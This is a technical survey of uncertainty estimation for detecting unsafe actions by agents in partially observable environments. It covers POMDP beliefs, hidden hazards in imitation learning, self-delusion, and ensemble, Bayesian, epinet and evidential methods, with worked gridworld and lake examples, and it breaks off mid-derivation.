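# Uncertainty estimation for detecting unsafe actions in partially observable environments

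## Navigation with hidden hazards: the problem and its terms

Uncertainty estimation in machine learning measures how much a model's predictions can be trusted. One use is in navigation, where an agent, such as a warehouse robot, a driverless car or a program in a simulated maze, has to choose each move on incomplete information. A move that looks ordinary can cause harm because of something the agent cannot see, such as a wet floor round the corner or a cyclist behind a van. A good uncertainty estimate would flag the move before the agent makes it. This is hard because the hazard is missing from the agent's input and the training data usually contain no accidents to learn from.

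### Acting on partial observations

The standard mathematical description of this setting is the partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains* (Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra, 1998) brought it from operations research into artificial intelligence. A POMDP has a set S of states, each a complete description of the world at one moment, and a set A of actions. A transition function T gives the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′, and a reward function R gives the expected payoff of taking a in s. The model also has a set Ω of observations and a function O, which gives the probability of each observation given the action taken and the state it led to. The agent receives only the observation, never the state itself. "Hidden state" means any part of the world that affects the outcome but that the agent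 does not observe.

In a gridworld, the agent moves step by step across a floor plan of square cells. *Sparsely Changing Latent States for Prediction and Planning in Partially Observable Domains* (2021) describes MiniGrid, a widely used library of gridworlds. The agent receives only the 7×7 block of cells in front of it and cannot see through walls or closed doors. Stepping into lava ends the run. Here the state is the whole map with everything on it, and the observation is the 7×7 block.

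Many different maps can produce the same block, so the agent has to draw on its history, meaning everything it has done and observed so far. The history grows with every step. Lauri, Hsu and Pajarinen (2022), in *Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes in Robotics*, describe the usual replacement, the belief, which assigns each state its probability given the history. It stays the same size however long the run lasts, and it keeps everything in the history that bears on the current state. After action a and observation o, Bayes' rule turns the old belief b into a new one:

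b′(s′) = O(o | s′, a) · Σₛ T(s′ | s, a) b(s) / P(o | a, b)

The sum combines the old belief with the transition probabilities to predict the next state, the factor in front gives more weight to states in which the observation is likely, and the denominator makes the probabilities add up to one.

Kaelbling and colleagues work through an example with four cells in a row and the goal in the third. The other three cells look identical. A move succeeds with probability 0.9 and otherwise goes the opposite way, and a move into an end wall leaves the agent where it is. Suppose the agent starts with a belief of one third in each of the identical cells, moves east and does not find the goal. Its beliefs should then be 0.100, 0.450 and 0.450 for cells one, two and four. If it moves east again and still does not find the goal, they become 0.100, 0.164 and 0.736. The agent now has good reason to think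 it is in cell four, although it has seen only identical empty cells.

For safety, which states remain possible can matter more than how probable each one is. Carr, Bakirtzis and Topcu (2025), in *Compositional Shield Synthesis for Safe Reinforcement Learning in Partial Observability*, use the belief support, the set of states with non-zero probability, which an agent can update from a list of possible transitions without knowing their probabilities. One of their gridworlds has only three observations: white for an ordinary cell, green for the target, and red for a dead zone that the agent can never leave, so the agent sees red too late to avoid the zone. But updating the belief support still requires a model of the world's transitions, which a neural network trained on recorded behaviour usually lacks, so its designers have to estimate its uncertainty by other means.

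### When an action is unsafe

*SAFEADAPT* (Anisimov, Belardinelli and Wicker, 2026) starts from a set of unsafe states, such as the holes in an icy gridworld, and labels an action unsafe in a given state if it has any chance of leading into that set at the next step. One step is sometimes too short a horizon. *Learning a Shield from Catastrophic Action Effects* (Shperberg, Liu and Stone, 2022) describes a chain of states in which every available action leads onward to disaster, so the real mistake was the action that entered the chain. A broader definition, under which an action is unsafe if it can lead to harm in the true state, immediately or later, covers both cases.

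Whether an action is labeled safe or unsafe depends on both the action and the state, which the agent cannot fully observe. Suppose a MiniGrid agent stands before a closed door, with floor behind it on one map and lava on another. Because the agent's view and history are the same on both maps, no rule that uses only its observations can correctly label walking through the door in both cases. Such a rule can at best give a probability of harm.

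Whether that probability is high enough to act on depends on the stakes. In a textbook problem that Lauri and colleagues use, one of two doors hides a tiger and the other a treasure. The reward is 10 for opening the treasure door, −100 for opening the tiger door, and −1 for listening, which gives the right answer 85% of the time. After one listen, opening the door that seems safe has an expected reward of 0.85 × 10 − 0.15 × 100 = −6.5, so an agent that is 85% sure should not open it. If a second listen agrees with the first, the probability rises to about 0.97 and the expected reward of opening the door to about 6.7.

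Unsafe actions can be defined by reference to an expert, without a list of unsafe states. In *Experts Don't Cheat*, Johnson, Tarlow and colleagues (2024) count a learner's action as an error if the expert it imitates would never take that action in the true situation. One of their tests uses a frozen lake where the expert always knows which patch of ice is unsafe and the learner often does not. This definition is convenient because demonstrations are easier to get than lists of hazards. However, errors in this sense are not quite the same as harmful actions, since an expert may avoid a harmless route out of habit, and a careless expert may sometimes take a dangerous one.

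### Training without failures

In *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?*, Xu, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) explain why training a classifier on many safe and many unsafe actions often fails to produce a good detector for robots that learn from human demonstrations. Collecting and labelling a comprehensive set of failures is slow, expensive and often infeasible, and a classifier trained on some failures may not recognise others. They watched one trained robot attempt a simple task, putting a square on a peg, and saw the square slip out of the gripper early or late, land tilted in several ways, or never leave the table. Failures on the road are more varied, and each example costs more. Shperberg and colleagues mention a dog jumping in front of a car as one of the rare events that designers cannot list completely in advance.

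*Data Pyramid for Embodied Manipulation* (2026), a survey of robot training data, found that failure data is still limited in scale and poorly organised. In the robot experiments of *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (2026), the monitor learned from at most 11 failures for one task and 14 for the other. Even a recorded failure may contain little to learn from. In these experiments, the operator stopped each failing attempt early, so only about two seconds of it came after the failure began.

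This explains the interest in failure-free training, which uses data with no examples of the unsafe actions the detector is meant to catch. With successful runs alone, Xu and colleagues can set a statistical limit on how often their detector raises a false alarm, but not on how often it misses a failure. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) states that a guarantee of catching failures would also require unsuccessful runs.

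Hidden hazards create a further difficulty. Xu and colleagues treat a failure as a departure from the training data, which makes sense when a towel is crumpled in a way the robot has never seen. But the agent may have seen many closed doors during training, so an alarm that responds only to unfamiliar inputs will not go off at one with lava behind it.

### Two kinds of uncertainty

Researchers commonly divide uncertainty into aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty. Aleatoric uncertainty is variation that remains even when the true distribution of outcomes or responses is known. Epistemic uncertainty comes from information the model lacks, and more information could remove it. Rolling a fair die is the usual example of aleatoric uncertainty. If the die has an unknown bias, there is epistemic uncertainty as well.

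A hidden hazard does not sit neatly on either side, and the literature files it under both. Gawlikowski, Njieutcheu Tassi and colleagues (2021), in *A Survey of Uncertainty in Deep Neural Networks*, put information lost in measurement under data uncertainty, their other name for aleatoric. *JUCAL* (2026) does much the same, on the ground that measuring more features of each case reduces aleatoric uncertainty while collecting more cases does not. *Performance Prediction for Large Systems via Text-to-Text Regression* (2025) gives the opposite label to the same quantity. Write x for the full state, φ for the part the model observes and y for the outcome. Then

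Var(y | φ) = E[Var(y | x)] + Var(E[y | x]),

where the outer mean and variance on the right run over all the states that fit φ. The first term is noise that even the full state would leave, and the paper calls it aleatoric. The second is variance that arises because x is out of sight, and the paper calls it epistemic. Suppose lava lies behind one closed door in four, and let y be 1 for harm and 0 otherwise. The full map settles the outcome, so the first term is zero and the whole variance, ¼ × ¾ = 0.1875, falls in the second. *JUCAL* would call the same 0.1875 aleatoric.

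This disagreement is mostly about the point of reference. *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs* (2025) notes that a coin toss counts as pure chance until someone measures the coin's motion. *Subjective Risk Decomposition* (2026) concludes that uncertainty is reducible only relative to a stated resource. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024) proposes replacing the division between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty.

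Young (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, proves that the usual division of uncertainty into aleatoric and epistemic is incomplete. In the proof, every training example comes from a place where the labels are coin flips unrelated to a hidden bit. The learner must predict the label in another place, where it equals the hidden bit. However many examples the learner collects from the first place, its uncertainty about that label stays at one bit, but a single observation from the second place removes it. Young calls this mechanism-reducible uncertainty, because only changing where the data come from will reduce it.

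The lava behind the door resembles this case. More runs that end in front of closed doors will refine the estimate that one door in four is deadly, but they cannot reveal whether this particular door is. A window would let the agent see. The match is imperfect because Young's hidden bit stays fixed, while a hazard that moves between runs has to be observed again each time.

The expert is the most useful point of reference for detection. Johnson and colleagues treat as aleatoric the variation in the responses of an expert who has the full input, and as epistemic the gap between the learner's prediction and that true distribution. Uncertainty about a hidden hazard is then epistemic because the better-informed expert does not share it, even though the learner cannot reduce it from its own observations. This convention separates two cases in which the learner predicts 50% for each of two corridors.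 In the first, experts split evenly because both corridors are fine, so no alarm is needed. In the second, they split evenly because the left corridor is deadly on half of the maps and the right one is deadly on the other half, so an alarm is needed.

### What a detector returns, and how to judge it

Most detectors work in two stages. A scoring function takes the observation, the proposed action or route, or both, and returns a single suspicion score. The detector then raises an alarm if the score exceeds a threshold. Xu and colleagues build their system this way and let the threshold vary during a task.

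Take ten proposed actions, four unsafe and six safe. The unsafe ones score 0.9, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.3, and the safe ones score 0.7, 0.5, 0.4, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.05.

| Alarm if score exceeds | Missed hazards (of 4) | False alarms (of 6) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 2 | 0 |
| 0.55 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.25 | 0 | 3 |

No threshold avoids every error, and the best choice depends on the penalty for each kind. In the tiger problem, a miss carries a penalty of 100 and a false alarm, which needlessly forgoes the treasure, carries a penalty of 10. The total penalties for the three rows are therefore 200, 110 and 30, and the lowest threshold is clearly the best. If a false alarm carried the same penalty as a miss, the lowest threshold would be the worst of the three.

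Designers of real systems face the same choice. The detector in *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (2025) computes one score from the robot's observations and another from its planned actions. When an alarm required both scores to exceed their thresholds, the detector still predicted 91% of failures, with far fewer false alarms than when either score was enough. The paper nonetheless suggests the more sensitive either-score rule where a failure could endanger people.

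Researchers compare detectors without fixing a threshold by using the area under the ROC (receiver operating characteristic) curve, or AUROC. The curve plots the share of unsafe actions caught against the share of safe actions flagged at each threshold. The area under it equals the probability that a randomly chosen unsafe action scores higher than a randomly chosen safe one, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. In the example, the unsafe action scores higher in 20 of the 24 pairs, which gives an AUROC of 0.83.

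A monitor with a high AUROC can still miss many failures at the threshold in use. In *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features*, a reduced version of the monitor had an AUROC of 0.985 but caught only 84% of failures. The full version caught 99% with 3% false alarms, while a competing method caught 95% with 6%. The full version's median alarm came 10 steps after the failure began, compared with 25 for the competing method, but an agent about to step into lava needs the alarm before it takes that step.

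False alarms are also a bigger problem when hazards are rare. The middle threshold in the table flags three quarters of the unsafe actions and one sixth of the safe ones. If only 10 actions in 1,000 are unsafe, it produces seven or eight correct alarms and 165 false ones. An operator who sees that ratio every day will soon stop checking the alarms.

If the score is meant as a probability of harm, it should also be calibrated, meaning that about 20% of the actions given a risk of 20% should turn out unsafe. Calibration error is the average gap between the stated and the actual frequency, usually computed over groups of cases with similar scores. If 15 of 50 actions rated at 20% prove unsafe, the gap for that group is ten percentage points. Calibration and ranking are separate properties. Halving every score in the ten-action example would change every stated risk but leave the AUROC at 0.83.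 A detector that gave all ten actions a risk of 40% would have no calibration error, since four of the ten are unsafe, but it would not help identify which four.

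## How imitating a better-informed expert leads to unsafe actions

Imitation learning trains an agent to reproduce an expert's choices. In a simulator, the expert is often a program with access to the full state, because such a program is much easier to train than one that works from camera images. The learner then copies the program's choices using only the images or sensor readings it will have once deployed. This saves a lot of training, but it can leave a hidden confounder, an unrecorded variable that influences both the expert's action and what happens next. For example, the learner's data may show the expert steering but not the hazard it was avoiding.

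*Robust Asymmetric Learning in POMDPs* (Warrington, Lavington et al., 2020) showed the consequences with Frozen Lake, a gridworld in which an agent can cross a lake, at the risk of hitting weak ice, or walk round it. The example below simplifies Frozen Lake and uses invented numbers to keep the arithmetic short.

### The lake example

Four lanes lead across a frozen lake, and a longer path along the shore is always safe. One lane, equally likely to be any of the four, is unsafe because its ice is weak. The expert knows which lane is unsafe. It takes the shore path with probability 0.2 and otherwise picks evenly among the three safe lanes, so it takes each of them with probability 0.8 / 3 ≈ 0.267. The learner sees the lake but can't tell which lane has weak ice.

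| Unsafe lane | Lane 1 | Lane 2 | Lane 3 | Lane 4 | Shore |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.267 | 0.267 | 0.267 | 0.2 |
| 2 | 0.267 | 0 | 0.267 | 0.267 | 0.2 |
| 3 | 0.267 | 0.267 | 0 | 0.267 | 0.2 |
| 4 | 0.267 | 0.267 | 0.267 | 0 | 0.2 |
| Average | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

The learner learns the probabilities in the bottom row. Each lane is safe in three-quarters of episodes, and the expert takes it with probability 0.267 when it is safe, so the overall probability is ¾ × 0.267 = 0.2, the same as for the shore path. A learner that samples its route from these probabilities enters a lane in 80% of episodes, and that lane is unsafe a quarter of the time. The learner therefore crosses weak ice in 20% of all episodes, while the expert never does.

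The learner assigns the same likelihood, or probability, to the shore path, which is never dangerous, as to each lane, which is dangerous one time in four. These likelihoods are accurate, since experts take lane 1 in a fifth of episodes, but a detector that flags improbable routes would have to flag all five routes or none. Always taking the most probable route could increase the danger. If the expert took the shore path with probability 0.1, each lane would have probability 0.225, and the learner would cross the ice every time.

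More demonstrations would not help, because 0.2 is the right answer to the problem that training poses. Warrington and colleagues prove this in general. Training minimises the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the learner's action probabilities lie from the expert's, and the minimum is the expert's policy averaged over the states that the learner cannot rule out:

π̂(a | b) = E[π(a | s)],

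where π is the expert's policy, b is the learner's belief and the average runs over the states s given b. In the lake example the smallest possible divergence is 0.8 × ln(4/3) ≈ 0.23, and it would be zero only if the learner could see the hazard. *Active Feature Acquisition by Distilling an Oracle Teacher* (2026) describes a similar limit on how often a learner can pick the same action as a better-informed expert. The limit depends on how ambiguous the learner's observations are, and no change of architecture or training method will raise it.

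### What happens in experiments

In the original Frozen Lake, the weak patch of ice can lie in any of nine squares. The reward is −2 for each action, 20 for reaching the goal and −100 for hitting the weak ice. An expert that sees the patch gets an average total reward of 10.66. The learner that imitates it walks straight across the nine squares and averages −26.6, although it could have got 4 by going around them.

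In a second task, Tiger Door, the agent can locate the hazard only by taking a detour to press a button. The expert already knows where the hazard is and never presses the button, so a learner that imitates the expert never does either. The learner heads straight for a possible goal and earns −54 on average, whereas pressing the button first would have earned 2.

Warrington and colleagues also tried a driving simulator in which a child runs out from behind a parked truck in half of the trials. Their expert knows whether the child is there and slows down only when it is. The learner's camera shows the same truck in both cases. A careful driver with that view would slow down every time, but the learner keeps accelerating and brakes only when the child appears, which may be too late to stop.

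Newer training methods have not removed the problem. In *RAIL*, Mammadov, Zuidberg Dos Martires and Stork (2026) built a gridworld called TunnelVision, where the expert sees all the cells around it but the learner sees only the three in front. The expert can reach the goal without turning, but the learner has to turn to look for obstacles. The expert succeeded in every run, while a learner trained on recordings of the expert succeeded in 12%. DAgger, an algorithm that collects the expert's choice of action in the situations the learner reaches, raised this only to 15%. When the researchers gave learners the expert's observations, all the imitation methods they compared matched the expert or came close, which is good evidence that the missing information caused the failures.

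### Self-delusion

A learner that lacks the expert's information can also misjudge the results of its own actions. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch et al., 2021) illustrates this with two boxes, one holding a prize and the other a frog. The expert knows which box holds the prize and always opens that one. A model trained on the expert's choices and their results learns that each box gets opened half the time and that the opened box always holds the prize. If the model then picks a box itself, it predicts the prize with certainty, whichever box it picked, although the correct probability is one half. Ortega and colleagues call this error self-delusion, in which the model treats its own action as evidence about the world.

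The same thing happens on the lake. Suppose the learner has sampled lane 2 and taken its first step onto the ice. Its training data contain no expert who entered an unsafe lane, so Bayes' rule gives

P(lane 2 unsafe | expert entered lane 2) = (¼ × 0) / 0.2 = 0.

The learner treats its own step as if the expert had taken it, and so infers that the lane is safe. But it picked the lane without any information about which lanes are safe, so the chance that this one is safe is still 75%. If crossing takes several steps, the learner will also predict each remaining step with complete confidence, because experts who enter a lane always keep going. An alarm based on per-step uncertainty would therefore stop sounding as soon as the agent was on the ice.

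Ortega and colleagues' remedy is to treat the model's own actions as interventions. The notation do(a), from the study of causation, means that something outside the modelled process set the action to a, so the action carries no information about its usual causes. Write θ for the hidden variable, here the position of the weak ice, and o for what the agent observes after acting. The two ways of updating are

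- conditioning: P(θ | a, o) ∝ P(θ) · P(a | θ) · P(o | θ, a)
- intervening: P(θ | do(a), o) ∝ P(θ) · P(o | θ, a)

Treating the action as an intervention drops the factor P(a | θ), which describes how the expert would have chosen. The agent can then learn from the effects of its action but not from the fact that it acted. Suppose unsafe ice creaks 80% of the time and safe ice 20%. After a creak in lane 2, an agent that intervenes raises its probability of danger from 25% to 57%. An agent that conditions on its action as if the expert had chosen it stays at zero, because Bayes' rule cannot raise a probability that is already zero.

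Ortega and colleagues compared conditioning with intervening in a task with five slot machines, one of which paid out 75% of the time and the others 25%. Their simulated expert played the best machine 60% of the time. With conditioning, the learner settled on a wrong machine in two of three twenty-round imitation runs. With intervening, it ended up playing mostly the best machine in all three. Three runs are only an illustration, but the pattern matches the theory.

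Applying the formula requires a causal model that includes the hidden variable and its influence on the expert's choice, but a network trained on recordings gives only the probability of the next step given the previous ones. A network can learn the intervening version directly, but only if an expert is available during training. The learner acts, the expert reveals what it would have done at that point, and training raises the probability of the expert's choice. Recordings cannot replace this expert. If the learner enters lane 3 where the recorded expert entered lane 1, the recording does not show what comes next, and another recording that starts in lane 3 probably comes from a lake with the weak ice elsewhere. Ortega and colleagues left learning from recordings alone as an open problem.

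Shao, Kleine Buening and Kwiatkowska (2025), in *Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding*, solve part of this problem. They distinguish variables that only the expert sees from noise that neither the expert nor the learner sees, such as gusts of wind that disturb both the actions and the states. They assume that the noise adds to the expert's intended action and that disturbances far enough apart in time are independent. The history from before the current disturbance then helps to separate the expert's intentions from the noise. However, the method still recovers the expert's policy averaged over everything the history does not determine. At the edge of the lake, the history contains nothing about the ice, so the average is still 0.2 for every route.

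Intervening does not make the first step safer either. Ortega and colleagues note that their corrected learner amounts to Thompson sampling, which draws one hypothesis at random in proportion to its probability and acts as if it were true. This works well with slot machines because a bad guess loses only one round and the learner learns from it. On the lake, the learner would guess where the weak ice is, walk down one of the other lanes or along the shore, and still cross weak ice in 20% of episodes. The correction gives the learner a calibrated estimate of the danger, but that estimate is useful only if something acts on it before the agent sets out.

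### Changing the expert

Warrington and colleagues change the expert instead of flagging the learner's actions. Their algorithm, adaptive asymmetric DAgger or A2D, repeats three steps:

1. It collects runs in the simulator, with the learner increasingly in control.
2. It adjusts the expert to increase the reward that a learner imitating it would earn.
3. It trains the learner to match the adjusted expert.

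In the lake example, if weak ice carried a heavy enough penalty, the expert would end up taking the shore path every time, even though it knows which lanes are safe. In both Frozen Lake and Tiger Door, A2D reached the highest reward possible for an agent that cannot see the hazard. In the driving test, it learned more slowly than plain imitation but avoided the collisions.

*Leveraging Fully Observable Policies for Learning under Partial Observability* (2022) points out that A2D needs an expert it can modify and trains that expert from scratch alongside the learner, which rules out human drivers and existing recordings. A2D also needs a reward signal, and it learns to avoid crossing from runs in which the agent hits the weak ice, so its training involves failures. It produces a safer policy but no score for judging another agent's actions.

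The 2022 paper proposes keeping the expert fixed and training the learner by trial and error, with an added incentive to stay close to the expert's choices. When Mammadov and colleagues tried this on TunnelVision, the learner never reached the goal, even though the expert had a better view. A learner trained by trial and error alone always reached it.

The RAIL method trains the expert without the information that the learner lacks. Two neural networks convert the expert's and the learner's observations into a shared representation. Training makes the representations of the same moment similar and those of different moments different, so they keep mainly the information present in both observations. The expert then learns to act on this representation alone, and the learner uses the same policy. On TunnelVision, both the expert and the learner succeeded in every run.

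RAIL depends on preventing the expert's pursuit of reward from altering the code. When this was not prevented, private information leaked back into the code and the learner's success rate fell to 18%. In another gridworld, the researchers trained a separate network to predict the goal position, which only the expert knew, from the expert's code. The network was right 25.4% of the time, about the same as guessing among four corners. However, RAIL has no formal guarantee, and like A2D it requires control over how the expert trains.

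Song, Rohatgi and colleagues (*To Distill or Decide?*, 2025) compared imitating a privileged expert with training without one. In simulated walking tasks, which approach worked better depended on how random the hidden dynamics were. They also found that an expert trained with extra noise in its movements could be better to imitate than a better-performing one trained for the exact conditions the learner would face.

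### Hazards in plain view

A hazard can be effectively hidden from an agent even when the agent observes the whole state. *Why Generalization in RL is Difficult* (Ghosh, Rahme et al., 2021) gives the example of a robot zookeeper that must find the otters. It can peek through the enclosure windows, which succeeds 95% of the time, or read a hand-drawn map that shows exactly where they are. The robot learned to read every map perfectly in the zoos where it trained, so it relies on maps. Although the map of a new zoo also contains the full answer, the robot has not seen enough maps to be sure of reading it correctly. If it reads fewer than 95% of new maps correctly, it would do better to peek.

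Ghosh and colleagues formalise this as an epistemic POMDP. The training data D are consistent with many possible environments M, and each episode takes place in one of them, drawn from P(M | D). The state of the epistemic POMDP is the pair (M, s), but the agent observes only the ordinary state s. If the prior over environments is correct, a policy's average reward in the epistemic POMDP equals its expected reward in the real, unfamiliar environment.

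In the lake example, suppose weak ice appears as a slight change of colour in the learner's image. A learner trained on only a few lakes may not know what the colour means, so it is effectively back to guessing among four lanes. This time, however, training on more lakes would solve the problem.

The best policy under uncertainty may therefore choose an action that is not the best in any of the possible environments. The shore path is an example if the lanes are shorter and the penalty for weak ice is large enough. An agent that knew which lane was unsafe would do better to take one of the other three, but an agent that does not know should walk round. Optimising for each training lake separately gives a learner no incentive to choose the shore path.

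Ghosh and colleagues approximated the epistemic POMDP by training four policies on different random resamples of the training levels, penalising each for departing from their combination. They then tested the combined policy on four video games with 200 training levels each. On new levels, it clearly beat a standard algorithm in three games and matched it in the fourth. When trained on only 50 levels of a maze game, the standard algorithm finished worse on new mazes than the random policy it had started from, while the combined policy avoided that decline.

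Resampling can reveal uncertainty caused by having too few training levels, but not a hazard that no observation shows. Learners that imitated the lake expert from different sets of demonstrations would all assign about 0.2 to every route, so their agreement would give no information about the ice. *When Does Adaptive Guidance Help?* (Haklidir, 2026) reports the same problem in a driving simulator, where models trained to predict partial observations agreed closely even when half of the surrounding vehicles were hidden.

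## How ensembles and Bayesian networks estimate uncertainty

Most standard methods for estimating a neural network's uncertainty obtain several plausible predictions for the same input and measure how much they differ. Models that fit the training data should agree on the answer unless the data leave it open. Deep ensembles, dropout, Bayesian networks and epinets all work this way and differ mainly in how they produce the predictions. An evidential network is instead a single network trained to output its own uncertainty.

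### Measuring disagreement

Suppose a detector has M predictions for an input x, each a probability distribution over the possible responses y. Its overall prediction is their average. Entropy measures how spread out a distribution is. In bits, H(p) = −Σ p(y) log₂ p(y), so a certain prediction has entropy 0 and an even choice between two responses has entropy 1. The entropy of the average prediction splits into two parts:

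H(average prediction) = average of the members' entropies + mutual information

The standard approach splits total uncertainty into an aleatoric part, which is the average entropy of the members' predictions, and an epistemic part, which is the mutual information between the response and the model (Gillis and Trappenberg, *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning*, 2026). Mutual information measures how much the detector would learn about the response if it knew which model was right. The detector computes it by subtracting the average member entropy from the total. Mutual information is zero when two variables are independent (*Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, 2026), which here means that every model gives the same prediction.

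Take two members that each predict whether an expert will go left or right.

| Member 1 (left, right) | Member 2 (left, right) | Total entropy | Average member entropy | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5, 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.9, 0.1 | 0.1, 0.9 | 1 | 0.469 | 0.531 |
| 0.6, 0.4 | 0.4, 0.6 | 1 | 0.971 | 0.029 |

The average prediction is 50% for each direction in all three rows, so a detector that used only the average could not distinguish them. The third row shows a weakness of mutual information that Gillis and Trappenberg discuss. It stays low when members give different but spread-out predictions. Some researchers instead average the Kullback–Leibler divergences between all pairs of members. This average is more sensitive to disagreement, but a single member can dominate it by giving almost no probability to a response that other members give a meaningful probability.

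For numerical outputs, such as a steering angle, each member m predicts a mean μₘ and a variance σₘ², and the split becomes

total variance = (1/M) Σ σₘ² + (1/M) Σ (μₘ − μ̄)²,

where μ̄ is the average of the means. If left counts as 1 and right as 0, the second row of the table gives 0.09 + 0.16 = 0.25, and the first gives 0.25 + 0. This is the same law of total variance that split the uncertainty about lava behind a door, except that the average now runs over models instead of hidden states.

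### Ensembles, bootstrapping and dropout

*Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles* (2016) proposed the most widely used method. The designer trains several networks separately on the same data, each from different random starting weights, with a loss that rewards accurate probabilities. At run time, the detector gives every network the same input, averages their predictions and measures how much they disagree. Using M networks takes M times as much memory as using one, and M times as much computation for both training and prediction. Five networks is a common choice, and Gillis and Trappenberg find diminishing returns beyond five.

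A large network can fit the same data in many ways. Regions of poor fit separate these solutions, so networks that start from different random weights usually reach different solutions, and these often disagree about unfamiliar inputs. Gillis and Trappenberg call deep ensembles the de facto gold standard, although their advantage shrinks once designers calibrate the individual networks.

Bootstrapping varies the data each ensemble member trains on. Each member gets a sample drawn with replacement from the original examples, so it misses about 37% of them and sees others more than once. Disagreement between members shows how much the prediction depends on which examples happened to be in the data. *Robust Explanations Through Uncertainty Decomposition* (2025) lists resampling alongside dropout and randomised training as ways to make members differ, and designers can combine them.

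Monte Carlo dropout needs only one network. Dropout, originally designed to prevent overfitting, switches off a random fraction of the network's units at each training step. The Monte Carlo version leaves dropout on at run time and passes the same input through the network S times, each time with different units switched off. Training takes no more compute than usual, but each prediction takes S passes. The thinned networks share most of their weights, so their predictions tend to be too similar. The dropout rate affects both the spread of these predictions and how strongly the network resists overfitting.

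### Bayesian networks and Gaussian processes

A Bayesian neural network starts with a prior, a probability distribution over the network's weights w. The training data D turn the prior into a posterior, p(w | D), and the prediction averages over all weights:

p(y | x, D) = ∫ p(y | x, w) p(w | D) dw

The entropy split works as before, with samples from the posterior as the members. The posterior can be calculated exactly only for the simplest networks, so designers approximate it. Variational inference gives each weight a bell curve and trains its centre and width, which doubles the number of parameters and requires several sampled passes per prediction. Markov chain Monte Carlo moves randomly through the possible weights, visiting each region in proportion to its posterior probability. It gets closer to the true posterior but takes a great deal of computation. The Laplace approximation takes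 less computation. It fits a bell curve around a trained network's weights, often only those in the last layer, in which case it leaves out any uncertainty about what the earlier layers compute.

Bayesian networks consistently do worse than deep ensembles in the benchmarks that Gillis and Trappenberg survey. One explanation is that the common approximations to Bayesian inference explore the area around a single solution, while an ensemble samples several solutions.

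A Gaussian process puts the prior directly on functions. The designer chooses a kernel, a formula for how closely the function's values at any two inputs should be related. The prediction is confident near many training examples and returns to the prior far from them. The time needed for the exact calculation grows with the cube of the number of examples, so it suits small data sets. The SNGP method replaces a network's last layer with an approximate Gaussian process and constrains the other layers to roughly preserve distances between inputs. It needs about one pass per prediction and detects unfamiliar inputs well.

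### Epinets

Osband, Wen and colleagues (2021), in *Epistemic Neural Networks*, sought the benefits of a large ensemble at a fraction of the cost. Their epinet is a small network attached to an ordinary one. It receives some of the larger network's internal features and a random vector z, and it has a part that learns and a part with fixed random weights:

output = base(x) + learned(features, z) + fixed(features, z)

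Before training, the epinet's fixed part makes the output vary with a random input z. Training rewards correct predictions for many values of z, so the learned part cancels this variation where data are plentiful and leaves it where they are scarce. At run time, the large network runs once and the epinet runs for several values of z. The whole model has fewer parameters than two ensemble members, yet it outperformed an ensemble of 100 at predicting several labels jointly.

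Joint prediction matters because it separates two kinds of uncertainty that look alike in a single prediction. Osband and colleagues use a drawing that could be a rabbit or a duck. If people really are evenly split over it, one person's answer says nothing about the next person's. If the network has simply not learned what the drawing shows, the first answer should settle the second. For two responses, an epinet calculates

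P(y₁, y₂ | x) = average over z of P(y₁ | x, z) · P(y₂ | x, z).

Suppose half the values of z give member 1's predictions in the second row of the table and half give member 2's. The probability of two lefts is then (0.81 + 0.01) / 2 = 0.41, and after one left, the probability of another rises from 0.5 to 0.82. With the predictions in the first row, it would stay at 0.5. But an epinet normally trains on single responses rather than pairs, so any link it predicts between two responses comes from variation across z that training has not removed.

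### Evidential networks and their losses

An evidential network needs only one training run and one pass per prediction. It outputs a positive number αₖ for each response k, rather than a probability. These numbers define a Dirichlet distribution, a distribution over possible sets of probabilities. The predicted probability of response k is αₖ divided by the sum of all the α's, and a larger sum means more evidence. With two responses, α = (1, 1) and α = (50, 50) both predict 50%. Under the first, every probability from 0 to 1 is equally plausible, while under the second, the probability is likely to be close to one half, with a standard deviation of 0.05.

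The difficulty is to train a network to choose the right sum, because the data contain responses and never the true probabilities. Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2022), in *Pitfalls of Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification through Loss Minimisation*, proved that common evidential losses fail to do this. The basic loss scores every set of probabilities θ against the observed response y and averages the scores under the network's distribution Q:

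L₂(Q, y) = average over θ from Q of L₁(θ, y)

The usual scoring functions L₁ are convex, so spreading Q out around the same average increases the loss. Suppose a coin lands heads once and tails once, and L₁ is the squared error summed over both sides of the coin. Complete certainty that the coin is fair has an average loss of 0.5, while treating all biases as equally likely has an average loss of 0.67. Certainty has the lower loss after only two tosses, and Bengs and colleagues show that the same happens at every sample size.

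Designers therefore add a penalty for moving away from the uniform distribution, multiplied by a constant λ. If λ is too small, the network still outputs complete certainty, and if it is too large, uncertainty remains even with unlimited data. Bengs and colleagues simulated a fair coin and measured the uncertainty on a scale from 0 (certainty) to 9.97 (a uniform distribution). With λ = 0.00001, the result was 0 after 10 tosses. With λ = 10, it was still 4.87 after 100,000 tosses, and a coin that came up heads 5% of the time gave almost the same figure. Some values of λ may fall outside both proofs, but the uncertainty would still depend on a constant that the designer picks.

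In a second paper, Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2023), in *On Second-Order Scoring Rules for Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification*, asked whether some other loss would work. They proved that no loss makes faithful reporting optimal, under conditions that cover the usual designs for both categories and numerical outputs. The definition of expected loss shows where the obstacle lies. If a learner's belief is Q and it reports Q̂, its expected loss is

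Σ p̄(y) · L₂(Q̂, y), summed over the responses y,

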